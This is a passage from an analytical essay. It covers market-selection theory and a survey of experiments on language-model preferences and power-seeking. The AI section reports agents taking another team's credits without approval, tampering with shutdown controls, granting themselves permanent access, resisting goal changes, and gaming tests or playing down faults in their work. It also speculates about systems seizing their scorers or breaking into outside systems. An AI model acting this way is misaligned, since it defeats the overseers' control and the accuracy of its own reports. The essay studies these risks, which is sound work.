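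The other owners lose $7.60 between them. They could pay him $1 to stop at ten chairs, and everyone would be better off. So the workshop is wasteful if we treat it as one agent with all of these people's goals, just as the hyperbolic discounter's two selves were. Its members have failed to make a deal, perhaps because the owners can't tell how many chairs would be best.

The owners could also give the manager more shares. If he owned 20 per cent, he would choose 11 chairs, and profit would be $49.50. Jensen reported that when investors took firms private with borrowed money, top managers often received 15 to 20 per cent of the shares. The manager is equally coherent with 5 per cent and with 20, but he expands less with 20 because the lost profit costs him more.

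### Which savers end up with the wealth

Economists have long argued that competition weeds out firms that don't maximise profit, whatever their managers want. Milton Friedman wrote in 1953 that a business whose behaviour happens to fit profit maximisation will "prosper and acquire resources with which to expand", while others will lose resources. Armen Alchian had made a more cautious version of this argument in 1950. Selection could therefore link coherence to expansion even if avoiding waste doesn't make any agent want more, because agents that accumulate may come to own most resources.

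*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys what economists have proved about market selection. In its simplest model, traders value each period's consumption by its logarithm, as did the immortal agent who earned 5 per cent a year. Each trader therefore invests a fraction of his wealth equal to his discount factor and consumes the rest.

Suppose one trader has a discount factor of 0.95 and another 0.90, and they start with the same wealth and the same correct beliefs. They buy the same investments, so returns affect both equally. In each period the ratio of the patient trader's wealth to the other's is multiplied by 0.95/0.90, and after 50 periods it is

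(0.95/0.90)⁵⁰ ≈ 15.

The patient trader then owns about 94 per cent of their combined wealth, and after 100 periods more than 99 per cent.

Neither investor is making a mistake. Both discount exponentially, so a trader who offers swaps between dates can't exploit either of them. The impatient investor consumes 10 per cent of his wealth each period and the patient one 5 per cent, so the impatient one consumes more in each of the first 13 periods. He cares mostly about those periods and would refuse to exchange his plan for the patient investor's.

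Mistaken beliefs can outweigh patience. Suppose the traders bet on a fair coin at each step, and the patient one thinks heads has a 60 per cent chance. He puts 60 per cent of his investment on heads, while the other trader, who knows the coin is fair, puts 50 per cent on each side. The error multiplies the ratio of his wealth to the other trader's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 after heads and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after tails, so after one head and one tail he has lost 4 per cent relative to the other. His patience gains him about 11 per cent over the same two tosses, so he still ends up with nearly all the wealth. If he thought heads had a 70 per cent chance, he would lose 16 per cent over the two tosses, and the impatient trader would end up with nearly all the wealth instead.

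Blume and Easley combine the two effects in a survival index for each trader,

s = ln β − Σ p × ln(p/b),

where β is the trader's discount factor, p is the true probability of each result, b is the probability the trader gives it, and the sum runs over all the results. The sum is zero for a trader with correct beliefs and positive for anyone else. Traders whose index is below the highest in the market vanish, meaning that their consumption tends to zero. In *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006), they draw out what this does to prices. If only one trader has the highest index, prices come to reflect his beliefs, even if they are wrong and he owes his position to patience.

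The result holds well beyond logarithmic traders. Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) proves that discount factors and beliefs alone determine which traders survive, provided that the total amount to consume stays within fixed limits and no trader could gain without another losing. Markets meet the second condition if they are complete, meaning that people can trade on every possible event.

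Blume and Easley assume that every trader always prefers more, so their models are not evidence that markets reward agents for wanting more. The models include no agents like the orchid grower, who has no use for a fifty-first litre.

### When the patient or the well informed lose

Each condition matters. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two equally patient investors can buy only one asset, which always doubles their money. One knows this, and the other expects it to triple. Given how they value consumption, each should save a share of his wealth equal to one eighth of the gross return he expects, so the informed investor saves two eighths and the optimist three eighths. The ratio of the optimist's wealth to the informed investor's then grows by half every period. If they start with equal wealth, the optimist has about 58 times as much after ten periods. The informed investor would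 take the optimist's money if he could bet against the optimist's forecast, but no such bet is available in this market.

If total resources grow without limit, an agent's survival also depends on how quickly its returns diminish. Suppose two investors both have a discount factor of 0.95 and earn 10 per cent a year. Doubling consumption halves the value of another dollar for the first investor and cuts it to a quarter for the second. The first lets his consumption grow by 4.5 per cent a year and the second by only 2.2 per cent, so after 50 years the ratio of the first's consumption to the second's has tripled. An agent with sharply diminishing returns, like the one Thornley and MacAskill want to build, will therefore tend to own a falling share of a growing economy, though the advantage reverses in a shrinking one.

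A less patient trader can survive if he has better investments. Kwon and Larsen (2025), in *Long-run survival in limited stock market participation models with power utilities*, study an economy in which one trader can hold shares and the other can only lend. If they are equally patient, the lender's share of consumption falls to zero. If the lender is more patient by the right amount, both survive. For example, suppose dividends grow by 2 per cent a year with a volatility of 20 per cent, both traders' utility is the square root of consumption, and the lender's discount rate is 5 per cent a year. Both then survive if the shareholder's discount rate is between 5.5 and 6 per cent. Borovička (2013), in *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences*, finds that under a more flexible model of how people value the future, traders with mistaken beliefs may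 survive or dominate.

Competition can also favour behaviour that serves no consistent goal. Blume and Easley point out that it favours the saving and investment rules that make a trader's share of wealth grow fastest, and that a poor but rational rule may lose to one that is inconsistent with rationality. Suppose a gambler who values money in proportion to its amount can repeatedly bet at even odds on something that happens 60 per cent of the time. He should stake everything each time, which multiplies his money by 1.2 on average, but his chance of having anything left after 20 bets is about 1 in 27,000. Someone who stakes a fifth of his money each time out of habit gains about 2 per cent a round in the long run.

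The gambler is as eager for resources as an agent can be, and he almost certainly ends with none, but it matters how quickly this happens. If 1,000 such gamblers start with $1 each, about six still have money after ten rounds. Those six have $1,024 each, which is probably more in total than 1,000 cautious bettors would have. Blume and Easley criticise a similar argument, which held that reckless investors can thrive as a group because a few of them get very rich. They are right that everyone in a finite group of such gamblers eventually goes broke if the betting goes on long enough. But if a winner could end the game after ten rounds and keep control, the cautious bettors would not have had time to overtake the gamblers.

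### Firms that pay out what they can spare

Some models of firms reverse Friedman's conclusion. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, define profit as the expected value of everything a firm pays out, discounted for delay. In their model, a firm has a stock of cash, its earnings vary randomly, and it fails when the cash runs out. They prove that a firm maximising profit is certain to fail eventually, and that its expected lifetime is finite.

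The reason is that cash kept in the firm serves only to insure it against losses (or, in the fuller version of the model, to fund investments with diminishing returns). Each extra dollar of insurance is worth less than the one before, until, at some level of reserves, another dollar kept in the firm is worth exactly a dollar. The firm should pay out everything above that level at once, so its reserve can never grow past a fixed ceiling, and eventually a long enough run of losses will use it all up.

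Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and its owners discount at 5 per cent a year. In Dutta and Radner's model, these numbers give a cash ceiling of about $84 million. A firm that starts with that much cash is worth $200 million to its owners and lasts about 120 years on average, so the eventual failure that the theorem proves can be a long way off.

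Now suppose the firm instead pays out a steady $5 million a year and keeps the rest. Its chance of surviving for ever is

1 − exp(−2 × (m − w) × y/s),

where m is its average earnings, w is what it pays out, y is its starting cash and s is the variance of its earnings. With $84 million to start with, this is about 88 per cent. But the payments are worth only about $94 million to the owners. The firm gains its long life by keeping money that they would rather have.

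Dutta and Radner also argue that investors would fund such a firm if its business were unusually good, because it could then match the return available elsewhere and still hold back some cash. If new firms of both kinds keep arriving, the cautious ones accumulate while the profit-maximisers fail about as fast as they enter. In the example, if one of each arrived every year, there would be about 120 profit-maximisers and 880 cautious firms after 1,000 years.

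Dutta and Radner identify several limits to this result. If anyone could instantly copy the most productive firm without limit, investors would fund only profit-maximisers. If returns to capital didn't diminish, maximum profit in their model would be either infinite or zero. Takeovers could also remove managers who hoard cash, as they did in the oil companies Jensen studied, though Dutta and Radner think expensive takeover battles might leave some hoarding in place. In Blume and Easley's model, firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, and only profit-maximisers survive.

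When the profit-maximising firm fails, its owners lose nothing they would have chosen to keep. They have already taken the money out and may have started something else with it. The firm was a means to them, as a POST agent's long life is to someone who doesn't mind how long the agent lasts, and a coherent owner doesn't pay more for a firm's survival than it is worth.

Schaffer observes in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm with market power may survive by hurting its rivals more than itself. In the market with two firms, suppose one raises its output from 4 units to 6 while the other stays at 4. The price falls to 2, so the first firm's earnings fall from 16 to 12 and the second's fall from 16 to 8. If the firm with lower earnings is more likely to fail, the first has improved its chances of survival by producing more than the profit-maximising amount.

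### What competition adds

Competition changes how much each agent has, so it can make some goals common among the powerful even if they are rare among agents generally. In Blume and Easley's simplest model, the agents who own the most after a few hundred periods are patient accumulators, and someone who looked only at them might wrongly conclude that rational agents in general accumulate patiently. Grace's suggestion that coherent agents may outcompete others is plausible for agents that have the same aims and differ in skill, but in this model the losers are as coherent as the winners.

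The effect requires agents with different goals at the start, since competition can't favour patience if nobody is patient. Wealth must also bring more wealth, and winners must keep what they gain. If a government taxed away the patient trader's extra wealth each period, or if he died after 30 years and left it to impatient heirs, the ratio of 15 to 1 would never appear. The effect also takes time, since discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98 produce a ratio of only about 1.7 after 50 periods. Competition may reward saving in one market, caution in another and harming rivals in a third. Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1957 that economists who rely on natural selection should model the selection process itself rather than assume the profit maximisation they think it produces. The same advice applies to anyone who expects competition to produce acquisitive agents.

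An agent can also lose nearly all its share of the world's wealth without losing anything it needs. Kwon and Larsen note that a trader whose share of consumption falls to zero may still consume more and more if the economy grows fast enough. If investments returned 12 per cent a period, the impatient saver's wealth would grow by 0.8 per cent a period even as his share fell towards zero. The orchid grower could keep her 50 litres for ever beside a neighbour with a reservoir, as long as the neighbour could not take them. The models of saving assume that agents cannot take each other's wealth.

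## Experiments on AI systems

A researcher can put the same questions to twenty language models, the systems behind chatbots, and measure how consistent each model's answers are. The researcher can then check whether the most consistent models' answers also show a stronger preference for power, a longer time horizon or more opposition to change. Economists could not make this comparison with savers or firms. But models differ in many ways besides consistency, and their stated preferences may have little connection to their behavior.

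### Asking models what they prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew up 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, because a model's answer can vary between attempts and can depend on which option comes first.

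They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ², and the chance that a language model picks x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μ_y)/√(σₓ² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 per cent of the time. The better one set of averages and variances predicts choices left out of the fitting, the closer the choices are to a single ranking.

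Predictions were more accurate for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The more capable models were also more decisive, and the largest had circular preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples of outcomes tested, compared with 25 per cent for a model answering at random. More capable models also gave lotteries utilities closer to the average utility of their prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time.

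Mazeika and colleagues also scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI, and compared these scores with the models' utilities. The models tended to prefer outcomes that gave them non-coercive power, but this tendency neither rose nor fell with capability. Larger models generally ranked coercive power low, though a few capable ones ranked it high. So the more consistent models did not show a stronger preference for power, and most showed a weaker preference for coercive power.

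Mazeika and colleagues asked AI models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after one to sixty months. As models became more capable, their answers fitted a hyperbolic discount curve better and an exponential one worse. Mazeika and colleagues took this to mean that capable models give considerable weight to the distant future, since a hyperbolic curve is nearly flat at long delays.

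But the agent that lost money to a trader who made offers on different days was also a hyperbolic discounter. If the answers described how the models would trade over time, the models with the fewest circular preferences would be especially easy to exploit this way. The experiment can't show whether they would be, because it didn't ask about the same dated payments again at a later time. An agent that doesn't discount at all, but worries that its debtor may go bankrupt, could give the same answers and never change its mind. The main analysis also left out models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve.

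The clearest sign of resistance came when models were asked about changes to their values. Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of outcomes, described a future in which the model's preference between them had reversed, and asked how much the model would like that future. Larger models were more opposed to reversing their strong preferences. The researchers cautioned that this doesn't show models actively resisting change. Some of the trend may also come from noise, because a model that answers at random will show no relation between the size of a reversal and how much it likes the result, whatever its attitude to correction.

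These trends don't isolate the effect of consistency, because consistency rose together with capability. Developers may also have trained their larger models more thoroughly to reject coercion. Making one model more consistent without changing its goals would provide better evidence, but Mazeika and colleagues compared different models.

### When the choice has consequences

Requiring an answer of "A" or "B" can hide a lack of preference. Someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album would have to name one, and the fitted utilities would place both on a single scale. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares forced choices with a method that also lets models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The extra answers help, but telling indifference from a preferential gap would also require Thornley's test of adding a dollar to one option.

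A more basic complaint is that the models in *Utility Engineering* gained nothing by choosing one outcome over another. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they claim to prefer. They first repeated the questionnaire with seven models, using religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task once for an outcome it had ranked high and once for one it had ranked low, and language-model judges compared the results without knowing which was which.

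The judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time (confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement. The models could do better, because the judges preferred the result 77 per cent of the time when Zhou and Ackerman urged them to make a strong effort. Models also wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful.

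If a model wanted its high-ranked outcome, believed the offer and could improve its chances by trying harder, not trying harder would be wasteful by its own standards. The results therefore suggest that the rankings don't describe goals that guide the models' work. But the models may not have believed the sponsor's offer, or their training may have taught them to do the same quality of work whatever the prize. Zhou and Ackerman also cite an earlier study in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance.

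Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had twenty models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. They argue that some earlier work described as a test of revealed preferences had only reworded hypothetical cases, for example by telling a model that it controlled a runaway trolley. In one of their experiments, each model made 900 choices between questions to answer. More capable models again made fewer circular choices (correlation −0.67).

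Some of the weaker models strongly tended to pick whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Without the six worst cases, the correlation was −0.60. In another experiment, on professional tasks, the correlation without such models was only −0.25, which chance could easily produce with 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models, because choices that go in circles are incoherent whatever the cause. This is fair if the worry is that a trader could exploit a model by rearranging its options. But a habit of picking the first option reveals little about whether a model has stable goals, so the evidence that capable models have more stable goals is weaker than the full figures suggest.

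The models' preferences had little to do with power. Given a choice between a shorter and a longer version of a job, they chose the shorter one more often when the job was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. The models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome.

Wang and colleagues also gave the models free time, with web access and a computer to run commands on. The more capable models did more, but they spent the time on things like drawing mathematical patterns or reading astronomy news. Sessions lasted at most ten turns, so the models had little opportunity to accumulate anything. The study also didn't measure how models value resources or how far ahead they look.

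In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), models chose actions with uncertain outcomes. The preferences inferred from these choices described the models' later actions substantially better than the preferences they stated. This is a reason to prefer studies of action to studies of stated preferences when predicting how a model will treat money or computing power. But the models' choices were only moderately coherent, according to Wang and colleagues, and a model's action in a simple test may be a poor guide to its actions elsewhere.

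### Models as consumers and traders

Economists have also given language models the budget tests they use on people. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, for example, used 25 decisions in each domain and scored the choices with Afriat's efficiency index, as Choi and colleagues did with Dutch adults. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that models in such studies look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others. It also notes that the tests are hard to apply to language models because the theory assumes one agent choosing from explicit budgets, while researchers must treat a prompt as the budget and the generated text as the purchase.

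Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, made twelve models choose between investments, each with an expected return and a standard deviation. For example, one asset might have an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and another 12 per cent and 20 per cent. If an investor values an asset at its expected return minus k times its variance, these two are equally good when k is about 2.3. A more cautious investor would choose the first and a bolder one the second, and neither choice wastes resources.

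All twelve models were risk-averse, to different degrees. They nearly always rejected an asset that was worse in both respects, and their rankings had almost no cycles. They did less well when something irrelevant changed, such as an asset's position in the list or the addition of a third asset not worth choosing.

A language model gives each possible answer a score, and at a standard setting the odds between two answers depend only on the difference between their scores. The model picks the higher-scoring answer about 95 per cent of the time when its lead is 3, and about 88 per cent when its lead is 2. An irrelevant asset that reduces a lead from 3 to 2 will usually leave the choice unchanged, but one that turns a lead of 0.2 into a deficit of 0.2 makes the other answer more likely. This fits Buchanan and Foster's finding that the order of preference was fairly stable but its strength was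 not, and that changes in strength mattered only when two options were nearly equal.

Thornley and MacAskill hope that risk aversion will make an AI prefer a modest wage to a gamble on taking over. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open-source model towards preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. So developers can adjust a model's attitude to risk, at least in choices of this kind. But the models had no portfolio of their own and answered with a single token, without reasoning first.

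Tests with small stakes may also be misleading. Forethought's proposal describes an agent with utility 1 − e^(−0.000001w), which is nearly indifferent between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001, so a test at these stakes would make it look risk-neutral. Yet it would prefer a 51 per cent chance of about $4 million to a 50 per cent chance of owning the universe. To learn how a model would weigh an attempt to seize power, researchers would need to find out how its attitude to risk changes as the stakes rise.

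### Taking what the task does not require

Some newer tests check for unauthorised attempts to gain resources or avoid shutdown. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office jobs on a simulated computer. In one, a cloud service was about to slow down because the team had run out of credits. The agent could reduce the service's use of credits and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts included tampering with the controls that would shut a machine down.

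Across 1,680 runs, agents took the shortcut in 86, or 5.1 per cent. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues varied the circumstances, with 210 runs of each version:

| Circumstances | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, but the task is critical | 4 |
| Vague rules about the shortcut | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
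| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The comparison between the two permitted shortcuts is the most direct evidence on whether agents seek resources for their own sake. Agents almost never took a shortcut that would not help with the task. Agents that wanted credits or longer running time regardless of the task would have taken it more often. They expanded their resources mainly when doing so helped with the task.

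Most agents did not take the shortcut even when the official route was blocked. In matched runs with a shortfall of 500 credits, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Stopping there would have wasted an opportunity if the agent's only goal was to finish the job, but not if it also aimed to follow the rules.

Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 for none. Capability doesn't seem to explain the difference. On the capability index that Wang and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57, but Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in about 17 per cent of its runs. Small changes to the setup could also make shortcuts much less common. In a follow-up where the official route was blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. They took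 it in only 4 of 18 after a reminder of the policy, and in 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues stress that a shortcut doesn't reveal an agent's motive. An agent may have misread the rules or repeated a pattern from its training. Agents wrote that they suspected a test in only 11 transcripts, but others may have suspected one without saying so. The jobs were short and had no lasting consequences, and more capable models have come out since.

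*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) made seven models administrators of a simulated computer system and gave them ten tasks in a row. An action counted as power-seeking if it gained resources, escaped oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task needed. For example, an agent asked to secure a login service might also give itself permanent access. In some versions, the agent received a warning that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests.

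Language models judged the logs, and Azarm and colleagues used human ratings to correct for the judges' mistakes. The corrected rates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 per cent per model over 2,800 tasks. Rates this low depend heavily on the correction. If judges flag 12 per cent of tasks, catch 90 per cent of real cases and wrongly flag 8 per cent of tasks without power-seeking, the true rate is (12 − 8)/(90 − 8), or about 4.9 per cent. If they wrongly flag 10 per cent instead, the true rate is 2.5 per cent. When Azarm and colleagues explicitly told models to seek power, the judges detected it every time, but subtle cases may be harder to spot.

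Azarm and colleagues found that models' resistance to goal changes and their exploitation of flaws in how the tests measured success were both more pronounced than power-seeking. The finding about goal changes agrees with the answers that Mazeika and colleagues got from larger models. But Azarm and colleagues did not compare consistent models with inconsistent ones, so their results can't show that coherence produces the resistance.

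### Training agents not to mind when they stop

A POST agent has no preference between lives of different lengths, so training must teach it to choose between them at random. Thornley proposes giving the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length and preventing it from seeing or remembering its earlier choices.

A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose short and long lives otherwise pay equally well, and the agent loses some reward whenever it picks the same length as last time. If it picks the short life with probability p, its chance of repeating itself is

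p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)².

This is smallest when p is ½, so the agent does best by tossing a fair coin. If it could remember its last choice, it would do even better by alternating, and would learn a fixed pattern instead of a lack of preference.

Thornley reports that the method worked well when he and his colleagues tried it on simple agents trained by reward. This shows that training can produce the behaviour his theory calls for, but not that the behaviour would carry over to a language model that keeps notes, or to real choices about shutdown that look unlike the training.

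### How far ahead a trained system looks

Training usually scores a system on one episode at a time, which seems likely to make it short-sighted. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger and colleagues trained systems within episodes and added an outer process that compared several systems and favoured those that had done best. This sometimes produced systems whose behaviour improved their results across episodes.

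The button that gives 1 now and takes away 10 in the next episode shows how this can happen. Scoring each episode separately teaches a system to press it. But over ten episodes, a system that never presses it scores higher than one that always does, so an outer loop that copies the better performer will favour the system that never presses it. Engineers who try many training settings and keep the system with the best long-run results are also running an outer loop, though a weak one if they compare only a few systems. Krueger and colleagues also found the effect in some learners without an outer loop. These experiments were small and don't show how strong such pressures are in the training of large models.

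Current models sometimes write code that passes a test without solving the problem, or play down faults in their work, to score well. Safety researchers in 2026 have therefore been discussing what a capable system would do if it cared only about its scores. Such a system might be fairly easy to manage. Its developers could satisfy it with few resources, as Mallen proposed, and one copy would have no reason to protect another, since each would care only about its own score.

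But a short-term goal doesn't guarantee restraint. A system that cared only about its current score might still break into outside systems if it expected to find information there about how the scorer worked.

Distant incentives might also influence a system that seeks only to score well. Suppose an outsider promises to reward it next year if it leaks a file today. A system that cares only about the score its developers record for this episode has no reason to comply. A system that cares about any reward anyone ever gives for its present action may value the promise more than a good score, and would then act as though it had a long time horizon. During training, when every reward comes promptly from the developers, both systems would behave the same way.

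A modest aim may not stay modest either. One copy with an unusually ambitious task might develop a larger goal and pass it to others through shared notes. A sufficiently powerful system might get a high score more reliably by controlling its scorer than by earning it, as the agent whose goal was only 50 posters might. These are predictions about systems more capable than those in the experiments, which mostly faced small temptations over short tasks.
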